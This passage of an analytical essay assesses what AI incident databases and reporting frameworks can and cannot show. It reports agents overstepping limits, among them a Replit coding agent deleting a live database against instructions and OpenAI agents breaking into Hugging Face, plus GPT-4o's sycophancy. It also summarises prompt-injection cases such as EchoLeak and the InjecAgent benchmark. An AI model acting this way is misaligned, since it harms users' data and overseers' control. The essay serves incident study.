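Correcting for miles driven is no more reliable. From December 2020 to November 2024, test vehicles drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues compare this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers, but urge caution. The comparison isn't worth making, because the miles come only from California while the incidents come from several places, and because the AIID includes near misses but leaves out most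 minor collisions. The rate per mile fell over the period, and the researchers suggest that the counts reflect growing deployment rather than growing risk. This assumes that the share of incidents the AIID captured stayed the same, and the fall in the rate could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

The study then argues that people who know the industry can do better than the software. Its writers used AIID reports to pick three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These are reasonable choices, but the writers already knew the industry's history and had seen the official data, which the paper also uses. A proper test would have several experts who hadn't seen the official figures work from the AIID reports, and then score their answers.

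Deepfakes have no official count to test against and no direct measure of use like miles driven. The researchers estimated use by counting "stars", a kind of bookmark, on eight deepfake projects at the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. They then used a statistical model to predict each month's incidents from the stars and Google searches, and treated the unexplained remainder as risk. This remainder jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, a new phase they called "endemic unmitigated".

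That result depends on GitHub stars rising and falling with the number of deepfakes people make. They may not, because one scammer can make thousands of videos, and many people use commercial apps that have no stars. The researchers varied the 24-month figure and other settings and still found the jump. These checks are useful, but they don't test whether stars are a good measure of deepfake production. The jump's 2022 date is also suspicious, since recorded incidents stayed near zero throughout that year and surged only in 2023. Much of the jump must therefore come from the adjustments.

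The same paper's claim that a TikTok policy of August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk has this weakness too. The database was then recording roughly one deepfake incident every five months, far too few to show that any policy worked.

The study's six-phase rules would have classed the period as "endemic mitigated", but the researchers overrode them and chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk overall. They say their deepfake phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk of each use.

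### Incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which looks for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, reaches a much more reassuring result. Its lead author works for an AI insurance company, and its other contributors include McGregor and employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Its incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts twice. Each series starts at 1 in 2023, or later if there are no data for that year.

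By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. To check whether the fall depended on one or two series, the researchers recalculated the ratio without each series, and then without each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and had almost no data for 2023.

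| Incidents | Use | Change in incidents | Change in use | Incidents per use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, generative AI only | Companies' spending on models, 2023–2025 | About 2× | 25× | 9% of the starting level |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending on models, 2023–2025 | About 3× | 25× | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | Messages to ChatGPT, 2024–2025 | 5.1× | 5.8× | 88% |

The last pair is the most informative because both series come from the same company, and it shows by far the smallest improvement. It covers only one year, though, and OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide a larger improvement. The other pairs compare quite different things. Companies' spending, for example, is a poor guide to how many teenagers confide in a chatbot.

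The index does not adjust for the capture rate, so any fall in capture shows up as an improvement in safety. The researchers suspect that growing underreporting is the AIID's dominant bias, which would exaggerate the improvement. If the capture rate across all four series had dropped from 10% to about 2%, the whole 80% fall could have happened without any model becoming safer. A drop that large in two years seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the result.

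The researchers describe some of the paper's other biases as conservative. For instance, the companies' figures include harm that they prevented, which the researchers argue inflates the incident index and so understates the improvement. That is true only if prevented harm grew as a share of the total, because each series is measured relative to its own first value and a constant exaggeration cancels out.

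A change in what people use AI for could also lower the number of incidents per use. Suppose people had 100 million emotional conversations with chatbots in both years, while automated coding tasks, which in this example rarely cause incidents, grew from 100 million to 3.75 billion. Total use would rise about 19-fold, and incidents per use would fall sharply even if both activities were as risky as before.

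The researchers admit that their incident index is a weak measure of how often AI goes wrong, and that three yearly points can't establish a trend statistically. They conclude only that use is growing substantially faster than incidents, which is probably right for recorded incidents. The paper on its own offers little evidence that each use has become safer.

### Bounds on the missing incidents

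Researchers can also calculate the range of answers that the missing incidents would allow. Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose this in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* for studies of whether more automation leads to more harm. They offer the theory but don't apply it to any incident data.

The method comes from the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 40% of recorded incidents involved a fully automated decision, and a fraction ρ of all incidents went unrecorded. If none of the unrecorded incidents involved such a decision, the true share is (1 − ρ) × 40%. If all of them did, it is (1 − ρ) × 40% + ρ. The true share therefore lies between 32% and 52% if 20% of incidents are unrecorded. If 90% are unrecorded, it lies between 4% and 94%, a range that rules out very little.

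Bounds of this kind need only one assumption, about how much is missing, and they can be calculated for trends too. In the earlier example, a database grew from 100 entries to 250 while use tripled. If it captured between 5% and 10% of harmful events in each year, those events could have increased by anything from 25% to 400%, and the risk per use could have fallen by as much as 58% or risen by as much as 67%.

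A trend depends only on how the capture rate changed. If capture did not fall, harmful events rose by at most 150%, and the risk per use fell by at least 17%. Changes in capture are much easier to investigate than the capture rate itself. For example, a roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) covering February to April lists 109 newly added incidents, many of them older events that the editors had missed until they ran targeted searches of non-English media. Those searches must have raised capture for some kinds of incident. For others, such as Tesla crashes, capture may have fallen as the press lost interest.

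Srivastava and Sah also recommend the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. If one group has RR times the risk of another, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If highly automated systems appear to cause harm twice as often as others, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. This means a hidden factor, such as a company's general recklessness, could fully explain the difference only if it was linked to both automation and harm by risk ratios of at least 3.4.

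This makes the result look more reliable than it is, because the E-value addresses hidden causes of harm, not uneven reporting. If journalists were twice as likely to report a failure when the system was highly automated, the database would show a doubled risk even if highly automated systems were as safe as the others. The share of events that gets recorded probably often differs by more than that between types of event, so an E-value of 3.4 offers little assurance about results drawn from news-based data.

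### Shares of news coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, sorting AIM's items into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the coverage. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes' shares are rising, some are falling and others fluctuate.

Unlike counts, shares stay the same if AIM doubles its intake by adding sources and every theme doubles with it. But shares always add up to 100%, so when one theme's share rises, another's must fall. Suppose AIM had 50 health items out of 500 in one year and 80 out of 1,600 in the next. Health's share would halve, from 10% to 5%, while the number of health items rose by 60%. A policymaker would be wrong to take the falling share as a sign that medical AI was becoming safer.

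The OECD describes themes as gaining or losing visibility relative to others, and keeps "reported by the media" in the title. This claim is sound if the software sorts the themes consistently. It doesn't show which harms are becoming more common, and the OECD doesn't say that it does.

On AIM's front page, the OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". At a conference in January 2026, the OECD's monitoring team had described the share as stable while the number of incidents rose. Either trend makes the raw count less alarming, because it suggests that much of the increase comes from the growth of AI news in general.

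The share of AI news that covers incidents doesn't measure risk, because it is a proportion of news stories rather than of AI use. Dividing by all AI news would correct for changes in how likely harms are to be reported only if a newspaper's chance of covering a given harm rose in step with its total AI coverage. Much of that coverage is about products, share prices and data centres. A boom in those stories would lower the share of incidents even if the number of people harmed was rising quickly.

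### Rising counts in annual reports and the press

The most widely quoted figures come from an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. It adds that AIM reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, and that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

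The word "reported" makes that sentence accurate, and the report also warns that the AIID is skewed towards English-language media and highly visible events. But Stanford HAI's summary of the chapter puts the rising count under a heading about testing models for qualities such as fairness and security, which it finds is increasing but not keeping up with AI's advances and deployment. The count doesn't measure how much testing companies do, and it can't show that AI is becoming less safe, though readers who see it there could easily conclude that it does. If the use of AI also grew by 55% in 2025 and the AIID captured the same share of incidents as before, the risk per use didn't change. Use probably grew faster than the count. The insurance paper's usage index grew by roughly 350% a year, although it covers only frontier AI, while the AIID also includes cars and older software.

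The agreement between the two databases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on the press. If journalists became much more interested in AI, both counts would rise. A crash register or insurance claims would be a more independent check.

The yearly totals aren't final. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the Stanford series as a chart, notes that the AIID keeps revising past years. Older years have had more time to have incidents added, so comparing current totals tends to understate growth. A fair comparison would use each year's total as it stood a fixed time after the year ended.

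Stanford HAI's report also includes a survey, run with the consultancy McKinsey, that provides a better measure. It counts organisations without incidents too, so it can show a rate. The share of organisations that said they had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent in organisations already affected but did not spread to more organisations, which is a different picture from a 55% rise. The evidence is modest, since companies may not notice or admit their failures, the survey left out China, and the increase from 30% to 50% describes only a small part of the sample.

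News articles tend to leave out Stanford HAI's caveats. In *Time* magazine, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential to cause harm "has become clearer", then gave the AIID's rising totals. He accurately described them as reports of incidents in a crowd-sourced collection of media coverage. But because the totals follow the claim about harm, readers may take a rise in reports as a rise in harm.

The press can report an incident count as a study, as happened with a post on the AIID's own blog. In a roundup of recent incidents early in 2026, Atherton declared that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues point out that the "study" was an informal blog post. They take the episode as a sign that the public wants somebody to make such declarations,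 and that whoever makes them has a responsibility to get them right.

The headline may well be true, since the FBI received thousands of complaints about AI-related investment fraud in 2025. But a list of incidents that editors chose from the news can't show how large a problem is. It can show that scammers use deepfakes in many countries and against many kinds of victim, which is a good reason to look for better numbers from banks and the police.

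Abraham and colleagues have some of the same problem when they use the AIID's entries to call deepfake harm "endemic", a word most readers would take to mean constant and widespread. Their statistics are much more careful than a blog post's, but don't measure how many deepfakes people make or how many victims go unrecorded, so a newspaper could still turn "endemic" into the same headline.

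## What individual cases can show

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen. This is true however the case got into a database and however many similar events are missing, because bias in which cases are collected doesn't make the collected cases false.

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on its Medicaid programme would get. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, a lawsuit forced an inspection of the software, which had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Until then, neither the state agency nor the vendor had found the error, despite complaints. The case shows that a faulty benefits algorithm can cut people's care without its operators noticing, however many others work properly.

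Selection effects don't weaken a proof of this kind, but a false entry does. Several doubtful cases can together make a strong argument. Suppose ten people each report that a chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves, and each account has only a 30% chance of being accurate. If the accounts are independent, the chance that at least one is accurate is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Ten newspapers that reprint one wire story, as happened in AIM's coverage of the Setzer case, provide no more evidence than the original story.

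A case also proves no more than its evidence covers. The Setzer case proves that a 14-year-old could use a companion chatbot for months, but not that the chatbot contributed to his death. Any case shows only what was possible with the version of the system involved. The developer may have fixed the fault since, and readers can't tell if they don't know which version it was.

### What entries leave out about causes

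Preventing a repeat requires knowing why the harm happened, and news reports seldom contain enough information for that. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need when the system is an agent, meaning one that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. They group the possible causes into three kinds:

- system factors, such as the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and the software around it;
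- contextual factors, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions;
- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out a step incorrectly. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume a humanlike mind.

Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Outsiders know that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model misidentified the attacker's text as a request from the user, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These two faults may need different remedies. To determine which one occurred and whether the fix is adequate, an investigator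 would need logs of the email, prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and a record of changes to the defences. Neither the AIID nor AIM collects such material.

Outsiders who can't see a chatbot's system prompt can easily misjudge the cause of an incident. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the cause was a change to the system prompt. An outsider might have blamed the training data, whose effects are far harder to reverse.

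Missing detail can also make different faults look alike. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same vehicle has two accidents, one when it brakes unexpectedly and the other when it misreads a stop sign. A database might classify both as collisions with physical injuries, although fixing one fault would not fix the other.

Even full access to a system's records doesn't guarantee an explanation of why it failed. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company had its own training records and logs, but could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

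Companies also delete logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, normally stored nothing for some approved customers. Megan Garcia sued about eight months after her son's death. On a 30-day schedule, the logs would be deleted months before a lawsuit like hers began, unless someone had flagged the conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier things, such as spending a user's money, though they acknowledge that this reduces privacy.

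Public sources occasionally contain enough information to study an incident in depth. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, official bodies published detailed investigations, and the researcher Carl Macrae used these and other public reports to identify 24 sources of risk. Richards and colleagues, who describe his study, note that most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such investigation.

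### Gaps in safety tests

One real failure is enough to show a gap in a safety test if the test could not have detected it. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used cases this way in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source for events involving AI agents, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm is possible.

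They compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases that each hide an attacker's instruction in data the agent retrieves. But 92 of the registry's records describe failures that involved no attacker, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still fail in these ways. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

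The gap would exist even if only one of the 92 records were accurate. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent security products and are using the registry to develop their own tests, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading InjecAgent's test cases. The benchmark's designers set out to test attacks, so it was reasonable to omit other failures, but a buyer would be mistaken to take a good score as proof of general safety. Kumar and colleagues audited only this benchmark, so others may cover such failures.

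The number of records can't determine how much priority the gap deserves, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Their own breakdown shows how strongly the registry's contents depend on who publishes what:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone found a flaw and disclosed it | 199 | 2 |
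| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |

A single productive researcher can change these proportions. The study's main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, and 24% of them involve real harm. One research website supplied 75 of these records, none with real harm. Excluding that website raises the share with real harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

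The same problem affects the comparison between autonomous agents and assistants. In the main analysis, 54% of records on fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. Most of this difference seems to come from how people learned of the events, so by itself it gives regulators little reason to restrict autonomous agents. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. Among failures without an attacker, all four assistant records involved real harm, as did 13 of the 16 records on fully autonomous agents. To set priorities, test designers would need to know how often each kind of failure happens per task and how much damage it does. They could learn this from developers' logs but not from a registry of public disclosures.

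*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes a broader claim about benchmarks on weaker evidence. Its 1,331 incidents involve harm, or a credible risk of harm, to someone under 18. AIM supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AIID 47. Coders gave each incident one primary failure, the one closest to the harm:

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, oversight or governance | 779 | 59% |
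| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The researchers conclude that tests of the model alone can't predict the harms most often documented for children. But they neither ran benchmarks nor reported scores for the systems involved, so the study doesn't show that any particular system was "safe by benchmark".

Some of the cases expose problems that an accuracy test would miss. In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. An accuracy test would have counted this as one false alarm, without showing that the school's procedure let armed police respond before a person had confirmed the alarm.

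Another case fits the argument less well. Students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into nude images. The girls pictured had never used the app, so safeguards that check only the user could not have protected them. But a simple test would have revealed what the app did, since making such images was its purpose. There was either no rule against offering the app or nobody to enforce one.

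The percentages are much less reliable than the individual cases. A reporter can see that a school or company used a system carelessly, but rarely learns what happened inside the model, so a study based on news will tend to find failures of deployment. Recording only one failure per incident also distorts the counts. The weapons detector incident is counted as a failure of the model's own behaviour, even though the researchers argue that the escalation procedure made the incident serious. In a sample of 150 incidents, coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 out of 1, and the researchers treat these results as provisional.

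They are less cautious about allegations. They list overreliance or misleading humanlike design as the primary failure in Setzer's death, although no court established that cause, and count it alongside 145 other incidents of that type. Still, whatever caused this death, a test that scores each reply separately can't detect a dependency that builds up over months.

### How harm comes about

A safety policy can also fail because its writers didn't consider a way AI causes harm. Hoffmann looked for such mechanisms in more than 200 AIID incidents, then checked the list against a random sample of 200. Three of the six mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where it is deployed.

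Chicago's use of ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system, is an example of integration harm. A 2024 evaluation found that the system led to about 70 police dispatches a day, which made officers slower to reach people who had called 911. These delays could happen even if every alert were correct.

A clear failure of oversight involved an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Voice recognition software, meant to catch people who sat the test for others, flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas based on those decisions. The case shows that requiring human review doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice an obviously faulty system.

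Neither example depends on how well the AIID represents the world. But the list of mechanisms may be incomplete, because harms missing from the database could come about in other ways. Hoffmann excludes some gradual harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

AI failures were the most common mechanism in the random sample, involved in 89 of the 200 incidents (45%, plus or minus about seven percentage points). Because the sample was random, this is a fair estimate for the AIID's entries, but the sample has the same biases as the database. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm in particular is underrepresented.

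In 48 of the 200 incidents, she couldn't tell from the available information whether someone had designed a system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. The distinction matters for assigning blame because it determines whether the developer meant to do harm or only the user did.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". The cases support a narrower claim, that simple systems can do serious harm. That claim is still useful, because it means that a law such as California's SB 53, which covers only models trained with enormous computing power, will miss many harmful systems. But to measure a correlation, she would need each system's capabilities and its rate of harm, and the AIID has neither. Simple systems have also been in use longer, so they have had more time to appear in the database. Individual cases can also suggest that capability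 matters. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did something that a much weaker model probably could not have done.

### How companies and others respond

Richards and colleagues use the AIID to study what people did after an incident. This avoids part of the problem with allegations. An apology, a lawsuit or a new bill is a public act, so a news article can establish fairly reliably that it happened, even if nobody ever tests the original claim.

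Researchers classified 962 incidents, with 4,743 reports, by who built the system, who operated it and who suffered harm. They then read the reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one report as a response. Of the 163 tagged reports, only five were official statements that the developer or deployer had volunteered. In the rest, companies answered questions from journalists or regulators, or others, such as victims and legislators, reacted. Even the five volunteered statements lacked the technical detail that another company would need to avoid the same failure.

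Some of the patterns the researchers report are weaker. The same company both built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. They take this as a sign that having an identifiable responsible party doesn't make a response more likely. But only 48 incidents had responses, so the difference is between about 16 incidents and an expected 22, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

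They also found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses, a difference that chance can't explain. Tagging may explain part of it. Editors began to tag responses in 2023, shortly before deepfake entries surged, and gradually extended the tag from companies' statements to other people's reactions. The 29% figure shows that deepfakes provoked many recorded reactions, but not that their victims were more likely to get redress.

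The absence of a response is the least reliable evidence in the study, because submitters don't add every article about an incident and a later apology could easily be missing. Richards and colleagues also compare two Microsoft cases. The company published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but launched an inquiry within a month when its AI harmed an organisation. They tentatively suggest that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individual users, which is plausible, but two incidents are too few to test the idea.

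### Citations in law and policy

The AIID's reports on one incident are detailed enough for readers to trace it from a school to state and federal efforts to legislate. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of female students had reportedly circulated among their classmates. A 14-year-old student and her mother met lawmakers and campaigned in Washington. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against such images, and two members of Congress, Joe Morelle and Tom Kean Jr., reintroduced a bill to criminalise sharing them without consent.

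The campaigners used the case to show that a harm existed and that its victims had little legal recourse. They didn't need to know how common the harm was to do that. The evidence was imperfect because police had recovered no images, although some students and staff reportedly saw them in group chats. The federal bill also predated this round of publicity, so the case can't have been its origin. Nothing in the account by Richards and colleagues suggests that legislators used the AIID. They heard from the family and could read the same press coverage.

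The case also influenced whom people blamed. According to Richards and colleagues, the debate over deepfakes focused on the people who make the images and largely overlooked the social media companies whose services help conceal the makers' identities. Evidence that a harm can happen may justify a law against it without settling who should be responsible for preventing it.

Policy documents that cite the databases often treat them as models for reporting rather than as evidence of harm. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act, the postponed reporting duty for high-risk systems. The draft names AIM and the OECD's common reporting framework as the most notable "other international reporting regimes" and says the EU will seek to align with the framework where possible, an aim repeated in the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance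 and reporting template*. The draft leaves out the separate duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out.

The term "reporting regime" fits AIM only loosely, because AIM collects news and doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. But the Commission didn't rely on AIM to show that a harm exists, how common it is or who caused it, so errors in AIM's entries don't undermine the guidance.

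*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the AIID in much the same way. It calls for a government-run incident hub at NIST that would "take inspiration" from systems such as the AIID. NIST's researchers could analyse the reports to develop standards.

Writers on policy sometimes use the databases to argue about frequency. In a report for policymakers, Hoffmann writes that the surge in AIID incidents suggests "current approaches to harm prevention may be falling short". They may well be, but a rising count can't show it, because the count also depends on how much people use AI and how many incidents editors find. Her argument for mandatory reporting is stronger when she bases it on the 48 incidents she couldn't classify, since such reports could supply the missing facts.

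### The OECD's common reporting framework

The framework that the Commission cites lists 29 items for an incident report, and governments can use it for voluntary or mandatory schemes. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, 2025) drew 88 candidate items from four sources: the AIID, AIM, an OECD system for classifying AI and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept the ten items that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others. Databases built largely from news have therefore influenced what governments may ask for in official forms.

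Only seven items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The framework would supply some of what an investigator needs:

| What an investigator needs | What the framework offers | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| How the system contributed | A choice of links, such as direct cause, failure to act or human error | Yes |
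| Who is making the claim | The submitter's affiliation and relation to the incident | Yes |
| Which model and version | The system's name and version | No |
| A way to repeat the failure | Steps to reproduce the incident | No |
| How widely people used the system | Four levels, from pilot project to widespread deployment | No |
| Prompts, logs and settings | No field of their own, though a submitter could attach them | No |
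| Safeguards in place beforehand | No field of their own | No |
| Whether a claim is an allegation, an admission or a finding | No field | No |

The information about submitters would improve on press-based entries, because a reader could distinguish a report by someone at the company that built the system from one by an injured user or a campaigner, and take the submitter's interests into account. The field for steps to reproduce the incident could be even more valuable, because an independent tester who followed them might confirm the failure without trusting the submitter.

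The lack of a field for a claim's status could cause the same problem as in AIM. Submitters have to say how the AI system relates to the incident, and the listed answers don't include "alleged" or "unknown", though they can specify another. A grieving parent might reasonably choose "direct cause". In a spreadsheet, that answer would look the same as a regulator's conclusion unless the reader checked who had submitted it.

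If regulators' files and press-based databases had the same fields, researchers could match their entries and estimate how many incidents the press misses, as they already could with driverless-car crashes. The framework may limit this use because it makes the date, the country and the name of the system optional, and researchers would need those details most. They would also need access to the regulators' files, since Article 73 does not require regulators to publish the reports they receive.

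Perset and colleagues designed the list so that anyone could submit a report, which is a good reason to keep the mandatory part short. They acknowledge that policymakers may want people with privileged access to say more about causes, and allow authorities to make more items mandatory. A regulator could therefore ask little of the public but require a company to give the exact version, the relevant logs and the safeguards that were active. It would also have to require companies to keep those logs long enough for someone to ask for them.
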